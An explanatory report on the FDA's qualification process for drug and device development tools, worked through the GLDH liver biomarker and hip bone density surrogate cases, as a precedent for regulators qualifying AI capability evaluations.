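# Qualification of drug and device development tools as a precedent for qualifying AI evaluations

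## What regulators mean by qualifying a measurement tool

An AI evaluation is a defined procedure that tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. It consists of a set of tasks, the prompts and software tools that testers give the model, and a rule for scoring the results. A company might ask a new model several hundred questions about laboratory virology and count the correct answers. A regulator deciding whether the company may release the model without extra safeguards must also know whether such a score is good enough grounds for that decision. The regulator would prefer not to argue this from scratch with every company.

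The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, has a formal procedure called qualification for measurement tools such as blood tests, scans and symptom questionnaires. When the FDA qualifies a tool, it decides publicly that any developer can rely on the tool for one stated use without proving again that it is valid. For drugs, the procedure has been part of federal law since December 2016. Qualification is narrower than the everyday sense of "qualified" suggests, and for anyone who wants to copy the procedure for AI, its limits matter as much as the permission it gives.

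### What the tools measure

Most of these tools measure either a patient's body or a patient's experience. Biomarkers, such as blood pressure, measure the body. The U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools* defines a biomarker as a characteristic that can be measured objectively and that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to treatment. A clinical outcome assessment measures how a patient feels, functions or survives, for example with a form on which patients rate their pain from 0 to 10. The FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) counts the instructions for giving the form, the format for recording answers and the scoring method as part of the assessment, along with the form itself. An AI evaluation likewise includes more than its questions, because a change of prompt can change the score even when the questions stay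 the same.

An endpoint is the outcome by which a trial judges a treatment, such as the number of patients who have a stroke within five years. *Endpoint*, an entry in the University of North Carolina's clinical research glossary, defines the term a little more strictly, as a precisely defined variable that researchers analyze statistically to answer a particular question. Strokes are infrequent and take a long time to occur, so trials of blood pressure drugs sometimes use blood pressure as the endpoint. Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it predicts a treatment's effect on that outcome.

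Congress distinguished two grades of surrogate. A surrogate known to predict clinical benefit can support the ordinary approval of a drug, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, a route for drugs against serious diseases. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, describes this route and the confirmatory trials that come after marketing. The virology questions above are a surrogate in much the same sense, because regulators worry that a person will make a pathogen with the model's help and can't wait to count actual cases.

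The FDA qualifies a tool only for a specific context of use, which is a written statement of what the tool measures, in whom or what, for which decision, and within which limits. Buckman-Garner and Thanh Hai, in *FDA Advances Drug Development Innovation by Establishing ISTAND as Permanent Qualification Program*, give the example of a biomarker that identifies patients with a certain disease so that a trial can enroll them. Qualifying the biomarker for that use doesn't establish that it can show whether the drug worked. Likewise, a model's score on a virology evaluation could justify further testing without being good evidence that the model is harmless.

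### Approving a product, clearing a test, qualifying a tool

The FDA makes three kinds of decision that outsiders often confuse. It approves a drug, such as a pill for high blood pressure, if the company provides what the law calls substantial evidence that the drug works and the agency is satisfied about its safety. It clears a medical device, such as an arm cuff that doctors use to measure blood pressure, if the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or approves it if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The third decision, qualification, is for questions that the other two don't settle, such as whether a fall in blood pressure during a trial is acceptable evidence that a pill will prevent strokes.

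When qualifying a device development tool, the FDA considers how accurately and repeatably the tool measures and how firmly the measurement relates to the outcome of interest. It does not assess whether a doctor could safely treat someone based on the result. To avoid confusion, the agency recommends that developers of qualified tools state prominently that qualification is neither clearance nor approval. A doctor who mistook a qualified research test for a cleared diagnostic test could harm a patient. A cleared test is not automatically qualified either. Its developer may reuse existing accuracy data, but the test must still meet performance criteria for the proposed context of use.

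Applied to AI, this means that a regulator qualifying an evaluation would be accepting it as a measuring tool, not certifying any model. A model could do badly on the evaluation, or do well and still fail on other grounds.

The FDA also distinguishes a biomarker from the test that measures it. *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020), the agency's guidance on the drug-side procedure, states in a footnote that qualifying a biomarker does not endorse a particular technology for measuring it. A drug company may use another method if it shows reviewers that the method performs the same or similarly. The device center qualifies the biomarker test itself. The example in the FDA's 2023 guidance is the sphygmomanometer (the inflatable cuff with its gauge) rather than blood pressure.

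AI evaluations seem more like the blood pressure cuff than like blood pressure itself. Blood pressure has a unit and an agreed meaning that don't depend on any one instrument, but "ability in virology" has neither, and two question sets designed to measure it could rank the same models differently. A regulator would therefore probably have to qualify a specific version of a test, run in a specific way, rather than qualify the ability and let each company choose its own questions.

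### From letter of intent to determination

For a long time, the FDA had no formal way to judge a biomarker apart from the drug whose trial used it. According to the FDA's 2018 draft guidance on evidence, *Biomarker Qualification*, biomarkers gained acceptance as results accumulated in the scientific and medical communities, and the agency weighed those results one drug program at a time. Its drug center set up a biomarker qualification program in 2007. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 13, 2016 put qualification into law by adding section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on medicines.

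Under section 507, the applicant, or "requestor", can be any entity or group of entities. Congress mentioned drug companies and research consortia, and the FDA also welcomes universities and patient groups. The requestor makes three submissions in a fixed order, and the FDA must accept each one before the requestor can make the next.

1. The letter of intent is a short document. It describes the tool, the need in drug development that the tool would meet, the proposed context of use, and the scientific reasons for thinking that the tool will serve.
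2. The qualification plan sets out the data that already exist, the gaps in them, and the studies that the requestor proposes to run, with protocols and plans for analysis. The FDA's reply lists the data that it will want to see at the end.
3. The full qualification package contains the results: complete study protocols and reports, analysis plans, the program files for the main statistical analyses and, unless the FDA agrees that summaries are enough, the data on each individual subject.

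For each submission, FDA staff first check that it is complete and understandable. Specialists then review it, and the FDA may bring in outside experts. A committee of scientists and senior medical officers from the agency's drug and biologics centers makes the decision, and the FDA sends the requestor a determination letter. The FDA aims to review the letter of intent within 3 months, the plan within 6 and the full package within 10. If the FDA refuses a letter or plan, the requestor can answer the objections and submit again. After reviewing the full package, the FDA can qualify the tool as proposed, qualify it for a modified context of use, or decline.

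The plan stage seems to be the most useful part of the qualification process for AI. The regulator and the requestor debate what would count as proof before the expensive studies begin, so the requestor can still change them. AI developers and outside testers often publish an evaluation first and argue about what its scores mean afterwards.

Congress did not, however, specify how much evidence is enough. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA decides based on the "scientific merit" of the full package. The FDA's 2020 guidance leaves evidentiary standards to other documents. In its 2018 draft, the agency conceded that the lack of a clear framework for evidence had hampered biomarker development even after the 2007 program began. An AI law that copied section 507 word for word would therefore establish a sequence of submissions but no standard of proof.

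### What the FDA publishes

Section 507 requires the agency to work largely in the open. It must post each submission's stage and when its status last changed, its written decisions, summary reviews of qualified tools, and any later withdrawal or change of a qualification. It must also keep lists of all qualified tools and of all surrogate endpoints that have been the basis of a drug's approval. The FDA's web page *Drug Development Tool Qualification Process* adds the requestor's name, the proposed context of use and the redacted reviews by each scientific discipline to the items made public. Projects that requestors abandon also stay on the public record, so later applicants can read why earlier ones failed.

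Congress allowed two exceptions to disclosure. The FDA need not disclose trade secrets from drug applications. Since an amendment of June 2019, it may also withhold information with "significant potential to affect national security" if a tool may help to develop countermeasures, such as drugs against a pandemic or an attack. When the agency uses this second exception, it must publicly acknowledge that it has withheld something.

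The statute's disclosure duty covers the data and evidence in a submission, which could be a problem for AI evaluations. A blood test works just as well after its method is published, but a question set may lose its value once the questions and answers are online, because developers train new models on text from the internet. Some questions about pathogens would be unsafe to publish in any case. Under the 2019 amendment, the regulator withholds sensitive material and says publicly that it has done so. This is only a partial precedent, because the amendment was written for security threats and does not cover a test that publication would merely spoil.

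### What a determination changes in later applications

Once the FDA has qualified a tool, the U.S. Code permits its use "by any person" within the context of use, either to support a drug's approval or to support trials of a drug that is still under investigation. This includes the requestor's competitors, even if they contributed nothing. According to the FDA's overview page, *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs*, companies can "generally" include the tool in their applications without the FDA having to reconfirm its suitability. A company that uses the tool on other patients or for another purpose is not covered by the qualification and has to justify that use in the ordinary way.

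Congress also specified in Section 507 that qualifying a tool does not change the standards for approving drugs, including the requirement of substantial evidence. Reviewers can take the tool's validity for granted, but they must still ask whether the company ran its trial properly and whether the results justify approving the drug.

The FDA may modify or rescind a qualification if the tool proves inappropriate for its context of use, for instance because new information undermines the original basis. The requestor can ask for a meeting before the change takes effect, and the FDA has committed to notifying companies whose studies the change would affect. But section 507 sets no expiry date or schedule for re-examination, so a qualification stands until someone reopens it. That is tolerable for a protein in the blood, because what it indicates will be roughly the same next year. An AI evaluation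 can go out of date within months because the models it measures keep changing, so its qualification would probably need an end date from the start.

Applying for qualification is voluntary, and so is using a qualified tool. The FDA describes three ways a tool can gain acceptance: through an individual drug application, established use in the clinic, or qualification. In an individual application, a company tries to persuade the reviewers of its own product that the measure is suitable. If they agree, the tool has product-specific acceptance. This acceptance can rest on good science, but the FDA is explicit that it does not make the tool qualified, and another company cannot simply rely on it.

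### The programs, and the reason for having them

The FDA runs four programs under section 507. The first three cover biomarkers, clinical outcome assessments, and animal models, but only models for drugs that the FDA may approve based on animal efficacy studies, such as treatments for exposure to a biological agent. The fourth, ISTAND (Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs), covers tools that do not fit the other three. The FDA launched it as a pilot in November 2020, and PharmTech dates the announcement that it would become permanent to July 31, 2025. Buckman-Garner and Thanh Hai mention organ models on chips, fitness trackers and AI-based tools among its subjects. These AI tools help to develop drugs. Their admission shows that the FDA will consider software as a measuring instrument, but it does not show whether anyone can measure the software's dangers. Outside section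 507, the FDA's device center qualifies medical device development tools under a separate program based on guidance that does not bind the agency.

The FDA qualifies tools to save effort. Without qualification, each company that wants to use a measure may have to justify it again, and each review team has to read the justification again. According to the FDA, this used to happen with devices, where every review team assessed the data behind a patient questionnaire separately for each submission. With qualification, the FDA assesses the evidence once, separately from any product review. A good tool can also make trials cheaper, for example by identifying patients in whom a drug's effect will show sooner, so that the company needs fewer of them.

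Whoever pays for the studies behind a qualification gives the result to everyone, including competitors. The FDA acknowledges that these studies often cost more than a single organization can afford, so it encourages companies, universities and non-profits to form partnerships and pool their money and data.

How much work an AI regulator would save in the same way depends on how often it would have to decide whether to trust the same test. Far fewer companies build frontier AI models than develop drugs, so the question would tend to come up less often. But each company releases new models frequently, and a regulator that had to decide on every release would face the question many times, often with little time to answer it.

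## How a context of use is written: the GLDH liver biomarker

On November 12, 2025, the FDA qualified glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. The applicant was the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit that develops measurement tools with drug companies and universities. According to C-Path (2025), 56% of its funding comes from the FDA and its parent department. The context of use for GLDH is three sentences long. The FDA's earlier letters to C-Path are public and explain much of the wording.

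### Why muscle disease hides liver damage

Drug-induced liver injury is the leading reason companies abandon drug candidates and withdraw approved drugs, according to C-Path's *Biomarkers for Muscle Diseases*, a poster of early results. Damaged liver cells release two enzymes into the blood, alanine aminotransferase (ALT) and aspartate aminotransferase (AST), known together as transaminases, so doctors monitor both in trial participants. Doctors usually become concerned when ALT exceeds three or five times the upper limit of normal, the top of the range in healthy people.

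Muscle cells contain the same two enzymes, so muscle damage raises the readings too. In *Serum glutamate dehydrogenase activity enables early detection of liver injury*, Schomaker, Potter and colleagues (2020) compared 40 boys who had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle, with 35 healthy boys. ALT averaged 378 units per liter (U/L) in the boys with Duchenne and 19 in the healthy boys. A boy with Duchenne who joins a drug trial therefore has ALT far above the alarm level before his first dose. If it rises further, the doctor can't tell whether the drug is harming his liver or the disease is breaking down more muscle.

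GLDH is found mostly in the liver, with less in the kidney, pancreas, brain and intestine and only a trace in muscle. Its blood level averaged 5 U/L in the boys with Duchenne and 4 U/L in the healthy boys.

### The letter, clause by clause

In the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), the context of use starts with the measure, "serum glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), a safety biomarker". Serum is the liquid that remains after blood clots. A safety biomarker indicates harm, so the qualification does not help a company show that its drug works. The FDA included no cut-off in the letter and referred companies to its public project database for details of use.

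The next part of the context of use limits the test to trial participants "with elevated serum transaminases due to muscle injury or degeneration". This excludes ordinary medical care and participants whose transaminases are high for some other reason. The clause is somewhat circular, since a doctor orders the test because the cause of a high reading is in doubt. Presumably a diagnosis such as Duchenne is enough to show that muscle accounts for at least part of the elevation.

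The words "when Drug Induced Liver Injury is being considered" describe the decision GLDH is meant to inform. A doctor already suspects the drug and must judge whether the suspicion is right. In its public announcement, the FDA described GLDH as additional information for making that judgment, so a GLDH result does not settle the matter alone.

Under the second sentence of the context of use, companies should use GLDH together with the standard markers of liver injury. The FDA lists these as ALT, AST, two other enzymes, and bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails to clear it. In its qualification plan, C-Path had proposed GLDH "in place of" ALT. The FDA's *Qualification Plan Determination* (2020) rejected this on the grounds that doctors can and should measure ALT in these patients, and asked C-Path to put ALT back or justify leaving it out.

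According to the last sentence, GLDH "has not been studied in patients with pre-existing liver disease". The FDA's concern was whether GLDH could reveal new damage from a drug in a liver that was already diseased. C-Path's early studies did include people with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and liver cancer, but C-Path used them to show that GLDH rises when the liver is damaged.

The context of use became narrower over seven years:

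| Version | Participants | Role beside ALT | Existing liver disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Path's proposal, 2018 | Healthy people and patients, in all stages of drug development | Used with the standard markers | Included |
| C-Path's plan, 2019 | People whose transaminases are high because of muscle damage | Replaces ALT | Not mentioned |
| FDA's counterproposal, 2020 | Patients whose transaminases are high because of muscle damage | Used with ALT | Excluded |
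| Final letter, 2025 | Trial participants whose transaminases are high because of muscle damage | Used with ALT | Named as not studied |

A context of use has five parts: the measure, the population, the decision, the measure's role alongside other evidence, and the limits. The FDA describes other biomarkers similarly. Its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024) describes a panel of substances in urine that companies are to use with the standard kidney tests to assess whether a drug has injured the kidney's tubules. For an AI evaluation, the population would be a class of models, and the other evidence would be whatever else the regulator knows about them.

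### The evidence for each clause

C-Path first had to define a high GLDH reading. The upper limit of normal in healthy people is 10 U/L. C-Path then compared GLDH with ALT in 758 people, some healthy and some with a diagnosed liver disease or injury, to estimate which GLDH levels correspond to the usual ALT alarm levels. An ALT of three times its upper limit corresponded to a GLDH of about 25 U/L, or 2.5 times the GLDH limit. An ALT of five times its limit corresponded to a GLDH of about 48 U/L. These estimates were rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower cut-off ran from 2.1 to 3.4 times the GLDH limit.

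Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. At the 25 U/L cut-off, GLDH was high in 126 of the 137 people whose ALT was above the corresponding level, a sensitivity of 92%. It was low in 618 of the other 621, a specificity of 99.5%. At the 48 U/L cut-off, specificity stayed at 99.5% but sensitivity fell to 83%, so about one in six people with very high ALT had GLDH below the cut-off.

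These figures measure agreement with ALT, the marker whose failings prompted the project. That matters less here because ALT misleads mainly when muscle is damaged, and C-Path made the comparison in people who were healthy or had liver trouble. C-Path still needed to show that muscle damage does not affect GLDH. Schomaker and colleagues tested this in 131 people with muscle injuries and 125 healthy people. Only four of the 256 had a GLDH above 2.5 times the limit, and three of the four had other signs of an underlying liver problem. This shows that GLDH rarely gives a false alarm in muscle disease, but because the researchers had excluded anyone with known liver injury, it does not measure how often GLDH would miss a real injury.

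Schomaker and colleagues had much less evidence about muscle and liver damage occurring together, the situation the FDA's letter addresses. One hospital patient with rhabdomyolysis, a rapid breakdown of muscle, went into respiratory failure, and the patient's GLDH rose and fell with the lack of oxygen. The researchers considered liver damage plausible but had no tissue sample to confirm it. They also gave a large dose of acetaminophen to seven mice with a mutation like the one in Duchenne. Five had liver damage visible under the microscope. GLDH was higher in all five, but ALT rose only in the three with moderate or severe damage. The case for GLDH therefore seems to depend largely on combining two findings from separate groups of people: GLDH rises with liver damage, and it does not rise with muscle damage.

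C-Path's plan included four further studies in people to confirm the relationship between GLDH and ALT, confirm that muscle injury does not raise GLDH, check whether injuries to the pancreas, gut and kidney raise it, and measure how quickly it leaves the blood. In the FDA's *Transition Summary Response Letter* (2018), reviewers objected that C-Path had cut its main study from 400 people per group to 200. They also worried that results from a single center, the University of Michigan, might not hold elsewhere. In 2020, the FDA repeated its concern about relying on a single center but accepted the plan.

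Aubrecht, Potter and colleagues published the confirmatory results in *Serum glutamate dehydrogenase activity enables sensitive and specific diagnosis of hepatocellular injury* (2025), while the FDA was still reviewing the package. They confirmed the normal range and reported excellent sensitivity. Injury to other organs that contain GLDH did not affect the readings. For ethical reasons they could not take liver biopsies from human subjects, so they compared GLDH with visible tissue damage in rats, using 32 toxic substances.

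The FDA also examined the laboratory test. Repeated measurements varied by less than 5% at 53 U/L, close to the higher cut-off, but C-Path had not tested precision directly at the lower one. It had checked whether fats in the blood distort the reading, but only at GLDH levels far above both cut-offs, so the FDA asked for data near the levels at which doctors would act. GLDH sits inside mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, and spinning a sample very fast in a centrifuge removes intact mitochondria. The FDA warned that the test might then miss drugs that kill liver cells without damaging their mitochondria. Reviewers also noticed that the expected values for five samples had changed between two submissions while the measured values had not, and asked C-Path to explain.

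### What a wrong reading would cost

If GLDH stays normal while a drug is injuring the liver, the doctor may blame the muscle disease and keep the participant on the drug. The injury can be fatal, and drugs are the most common cause of acute liver failure in the United States and Europe. After a false alarm, the participant may lose a treatment that was working, and the company may give up on a useful drug.

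C-Path originally intended a normal GLDH to rule out liver injury. It aimed for an observed sensitivity of at least 90%, with a lower confidence bound of at least 85%. In 2018 the FDA considered this too lenient for ruling out injury and suggested a lower bound of 90%. C-Path replied that this would take a larger study. In 2020 the FDA acknowledged the difficulty but still asked for more precise estimates, and it told C-Path to revise the claim that a normal GLDH eliminates drug-induced injury. Of 18 patients with cirrhosis who met the ALT and bilirubin criteria for liver injury, 6 had no rise in GLDH. The requirement to use GLDH with the other markers limits the harm from such a miss, because the doctor still has a bilirubin result to consider.

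A later analysis suggests the FDA was right to be careful. Sarma, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Serum Glutamate Dehydrogenase (GLDH) for Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, pooled six studies with 1,617 participants and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 86%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had drug-induced liver injury, GLDH would miss 13 and raise a false alarm in 126 of the other 900. The researchers had little confidence in these estimates, partly because some studies selected patients in ways that can distort accuracy. The six studies used cut-offs of 12 U/L or lower, which probably partly explains why they had more false alarms than C-Path found with its 25 U/L cut-off. Sarma and colleagues advise doctors not to rule out liver injury based on a normal GLDH result alone if they still have good reason to suspect it.

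### Changing one clause

Suppose a company wants to use GLDH in a trial for people with chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. The enzyme, the laboratory test and the question about the drug would all be the same, and only the population would be different.

The evidence on the laboratory test would mostly still apply, because a machine that measures 53 U/L precisely in one patient's serum should do so in another's. The cut-offs would not carry over, because C-Path derived them from a normal limit of 10 U/L in healthy people, and *Glutamate dehydrogenase activity and non-ınvasive fibrosis ındices (APRI, AAR, FIB-4)* found elevated GLDH in patients with hepatitis B and liver cancer. A participant whose GLDH was 30 U/L because of hepatitis would exceed a cut-off before taking any of the drug.

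The specificity figure would also stop applying, because it describes how seldom GLDH is high in people with healthy livers. In hepatitis, GLDH can rise because the infection flares up or the disease gets worse, and the FDA doubted that the test could distinguish either from harm by a drug. The agency also noted that GLDH activity may fall as liver disease advances and the organ has less reserve, so the test might miss further damage by a drug in a severely diseased liver.

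To extend the context of use to people with liver disease, C-Path would have to follow them over time, learn how much their GLDH varies without the drug being tested, and show that injury from the drug can be distinguished from that variation. Such studies would have to be large, since the FDA had already warned that 200 patients were too few to describe GLDH across different liver diseases, severities and ages. C-Path instead narrowed its proposal to people with muscle damage, for whom its evidence was better.

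### The review dates

C-Path sent the FDA a summary of the project on May 22, 2018, and received comments on October 25. The FDA declared the qualification plan ready for review on November 14, 2019, and accepted it on May 13, 2020, within its six-month target. C-Path then took about three and a half years to run the studies and assemble the full package. The FDA received the package on December 2, 2023, and qualified GLDH on November 12, 2025, just over 23 months later. Its target for this stage is 10 months. The FDA may have spent some of the extra time on the initial check for completeness, since the letter gives only the date of receipt. Aubrecht, a lead researcher on the project, counted more than 10 years from the team's first study to the qualification.

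## Hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures: evidence that grows with the stakes

On December 19, 2025, about five weeks after qualifying GLDH, the FDA qualified hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint, so a trial can now judge an osteoporosis drug by bone density scans instead of fractures. The stakes are much higher than for GLDH, which adds to what a doctor already knows about a patient's liver. According to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), which applied for the qualification, this was the first surrogate endpoint to pass through the biomarker program.

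Osteoporosis weakens bones until a minor fall can break them. Doctors diagnose it with dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a low-dose scan that estimates how much mineral a bone contains. In its announcement, the FDA (2025) defined the qualified measure as the percentage change in total hip bone mineral density from the start of treatment to 24 months. Companies may use it to test experimental drugs in phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally precede approval, but only for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The FDA called density a "validated" surrogate, the grade that can support ordinary approval. It did not state in the announcement how large an increase a drug must achieve.

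Drug companies wanted a surrogate because fractures are so infrequent that a trial needs thousands of women to record enough of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports in *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* that these trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, often run for three to five years or more, and cost more than $500 million. IFP expects trials that use density as the endpoint to enroll 500 to 1,000 people and cost less than $100 million. It also expects them to take less than 18 months, which seems too optimistic because the FDA qualified a change in density measured at 24 months.

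### The pooled trials

Doctors had used bone density since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial measured it as well as counting fractures. The evidence for a surrogate therefore already existed, but it was scattered among the companies that had run the trials. In 2013, a group of academics founded the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) to collect it. They ended up with 52 randomized trials with 160,000 participants, from about 15 companies, according to Dennis Black, one of the project's leaders, in the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research's press release *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025). The team had roughly $2 million for more than a decade of work. It used much of its time tracing datasets that had changed hands in mergers and negotiating for permission to use them.

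In March 2024, according to ASBMR (2024), the FDA told the team that it would rule within 10 months, but the ruling took almost 21 months. In July 2025, while the application was still pending, the FDA granted product-specific acceptance to one company, Entera Bio, allowing it to use bone density as the endpoint in its phase 3 trials.

### Comparing trials instead of patients

Women with low bone density break more bones. FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016), a submission to the FDA, describes a study that followed 9,704 American women. Hip fractures were about ten times as common in the quarter of women with the lowest hip bone density as in the quarter with the highest.

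This makes density a good way to identify women at risk, but it does not prove that raising density with a drug prevents fractures. Women with dense bones may also be stronger, better nourished or steadier on their feet, and a drug that adds mineral to a frail woman's hip gives her none of those advantages. Tracking individual patients within a drug trial only partly solves this problem, because the women whose density rises most might also take their pills more reliably and look after their health in other ways.

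A regulator needs to know whether a drug's effect on density predicts its effect on fractures. Both effects are differences between randomized groups, so each trial supplies one pair of numbers, and researchers need many trials to see whether larger effects on density go with larger effects on fractures. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, carried out this analysis for SABRE using 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. Of those trials, 14 or 15 had the 24-month density readings relevant to the qualified use. The statistical case rests on far fewer trials than the 52 in the announcements.

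For each trial, the researchers first calculated the average percentage change in hip density in the treated group and subtracted the average change in the placebo group. If density rose by 3% on the drug and fell by 1% on placebo, the difference would be 4 percentage points.

They then calculated the drug's effect on fractures as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means the drug made no difference, and a ratio of 0.5 means it halved the risk. For most fractures they knew the date, so they used a hazard ratio, which compares fracture rates over time. Vertebral fractures often show up only on a scheduled X-ray, so for these they used an odds ratio, which compares how many women in each group had a fracture by the end.

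Finally, they plotted each trial as a point and fitted a straight line:

log(fracture ratio) = *a* + *b* × (density difference)

On a logarithmic scale, halving and doubling the risk are equally large effects in opposite directions. Trials that measured the fracture effect more precisely, usually because they recorded more fractures, were given more weight in fitting the line. The fitted *b* was negative, which means that drugs with larger effects on density also prevented more fractures.

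The trial-level R-squared, written *r*², is the share of the between-trial variation in fracture effects that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every trial falls exactly on the line and 0 if the line accounts for none of the variation. An *r*² of 0.7 does not mean that the surrogate is right 70% of the time.

| Fracture type | Trials | Fractures | *r*² at 24 months (95% confidence interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
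|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral, on X-ray | 14 | 4,402 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43 |
| All clinical | 15 | 7,353 | 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) | 2.04 |
| Non-vertebral | 15 | 6,440 | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 2.13 |
| Hip | 14 | 837 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 3.07 |

"All clinical" combines non-vertebral fractures with vertebral fractures that caused symptoms. The thresholds in the last column are in percentage points of density.

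Researchers often treat an *r*² above 0.65 as a sign of a strong surrogate, but no regulator has made that figure a rule. IFP points out that diastolic blood pressure, a long-accepted surrogate for stroke, reaches only 0.58. Hip bone density exceeds 0.65 for vertebral fractures and for all clinical fractures. It falls well short for hip fractures, even though FNIH originally proposed it as a surrogate specifically for hip and non-vertebral fractures. Part of the reason is probably that hip fractures are rare, so each trial's estimate of the treatment effect on them is imprecise, which scatters the points in the regression. The confidence intervals are all wide because each regression includes only 14 or 15 trials.

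The same analysis helps explain the wording of the context of use. When Vilaca and colleagues used density at 12 months instead of 24, *r*² dropped to 0.59 for vertebral fractures and 0.27 for hip fractures. They preferred the hip to the spine because worn joints and calcium deposits in the aorta can distort spinal readings in older people. The FDA favored percentage change over absolute density because it doesn't depend on the scanner's manufacturer.

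### How large an increase is enough

A company cannot judge from a strong correlation alone whether its own drug has passed, so the SABRE researchers calculated a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest difference in density that predicts a real reduction in fractures. They drew a band around the fitted line that should contain about 95% of new trials. For a small gain in density, the band extends above a fracture ratio of 1, so the drug might do nothing or even cause fractures. The whole band moves down as the gain gets larger, and the threshold is the gain at which the band's upper edge reaches 1.

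The thresholds differ by fracture type. A drug that raised density by 2.5 points more than placebo would meet the thresholds for vertebral fractures and for all clinical fractures but not for hip fractures, which are especially dangerous. According to IFP, a person who breaks a hip has a 25% chance of dying within a year.

In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) tested the method on ARCH, a trial they had left out when calculating the thresholds. Its 4,093 participants were postmenopausal women. One group took romosozumab, which builds bone and slows its loss, for 12 months and then switched to alendronate, an older drug that only slows the loss. The other group took alendronate throughout. At 24 months, density had risen 3.81 points more in the romosozumab group.

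That is above the thresholds of 1.43 for vertebral fractures and 2.04 for clinical fractures, so the method predicts that romosozumab prevents more of both than alendronate alone. Both predictions were correct, with an odds ratio of 0.50 for vertebral fractures (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.64) and a hazard ratio of 0.73 for clinical fractures (0.61 to 0.88). The hazard ratio means that women in the romosozumab group had clinical fractures at a 27% lower rate.

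The researchers checked two more trials in the same way, and the prediction was right both times. Density rose by 5.53 points more than in the control group in FRAME and by 4.30 points more in ACTIVExtend. The odds ratio for vertebral fractures was 0.26 in FRAME and 0.15 in ACTIVExtend, so the trial with the larger gain in density had the smaller reduction in fractures, although ACTIVExtend was small and its estimate imprecise. The researchers stress that passing the threshold predicts that a drug prevents fractures but doesn't predict how many it prevents.

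All three trials tested drugs that worked, so they couldn't show how often an ineffective drug would pass. The 12-month analysis includes one reassuring case, a trial of a parathyroid hormone drug in which the hazard ratio for clinical fractures was above 1. The drug's effect on density was below the threshold, so the method would not have predicted a benefit. But the researchers included that trial when fitting the line, which makes it a weaker test than ARCH.

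The thresholds are uncertain. For clinical fractures, the 95% confidence interval around the threshold of 2.04 ran from 1.52 to 2.60. When the researchers limited the analysis to drugs that slow bone loss, the estimate barely changed, but the upper end of the interval rose to 5.77, higher than the density difference in any of the three trials above.

### Fluoride and other ways to be wrong

Researchers had relied on bone density before. In a 1990 trial of fluoride as a treatment for osteoporosis, spinal bone density rose, but the treated women did not have fewer vertebral fractures. According to IFP, later studies found that this was because fluoride replaces part of the mineral that makes bone hard, leaving the bone denser but more brittle. A scan measures the extra density but cannot detect the brittleness.

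The fluoride result badly damaged confidence in bone density as a surrogate. In 1991, researchers reported an apparent rise in fractures among some patients in the third year of a trial of another drug, etidronate. They suspected the rise was due to chance, and the drug reduced fractures overall. IFP thinks people took the rise more seriously than it deserved because of the fluoride result. Since the mid-1990s, companies have won approval for osteoporosis drugs with large trials that count fractures.

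None of the 22 placebo-controlled trials in SABRE's regressions tested fluoride, which would have appeared on the plot as a large gain in density without a matching reduction in fractures. The *r*² of 0.73 therefore describes drugs that act on the cells that build and break down bone. It can't show how well density would predict the effect on fractures of a treatment that changes the bone material itself.

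IFP considers fluoride an exception that is largely irrelevant to modern drugs, because companies must now show in animals that a drug's effect on density goes along with stronger bone before they test it in people, and fluoride would fail that test. This is reasonable, but it means that the animal studies, not the hip scan, protect against drugs that raise density without strengthening bone. FNIH seems to have seen the need for such protection, since its submission proposed that a company relying on density also provide laboratory evidence that bone quality is normal or better and randomized trial evidence that the drug reduces vertebral fractures.

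Vilaca and colleagues also looked for differences between the mechanisms that SABRE did cover. Most of their trials tested drugs that slow bone loss. In the 24-month analysis, only two drugs worked differently: teriparatide, which builds bone, and odanacatib, which slows the breakdown of bone while largely preserving its formation. The results for both fell on the regression line. In the 12-month analysis, five of the 21 trials tested drugs with other mechanisms. Romosozumab raised density by about 6%, far more than any other drug, but its result stayed within the prediction band. The three parathyroid hormone drugs prevented more vertebral fractures than their density gains predicted. Five trials were too few for a separate regression, so there is only limited evidence that the relationship holds for other mechanisms.

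*Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) argues that a drug with a new mechanism may need more evidence if it affects fractures in ways that density does not reflect. It also warns doctors not to apply SABRE's result to individuals. SABRE found fewer fractures in groups with larger average gains in density, which does not show that a particular woman whose density rises is less likely to break a bone than one whose density stays the same.

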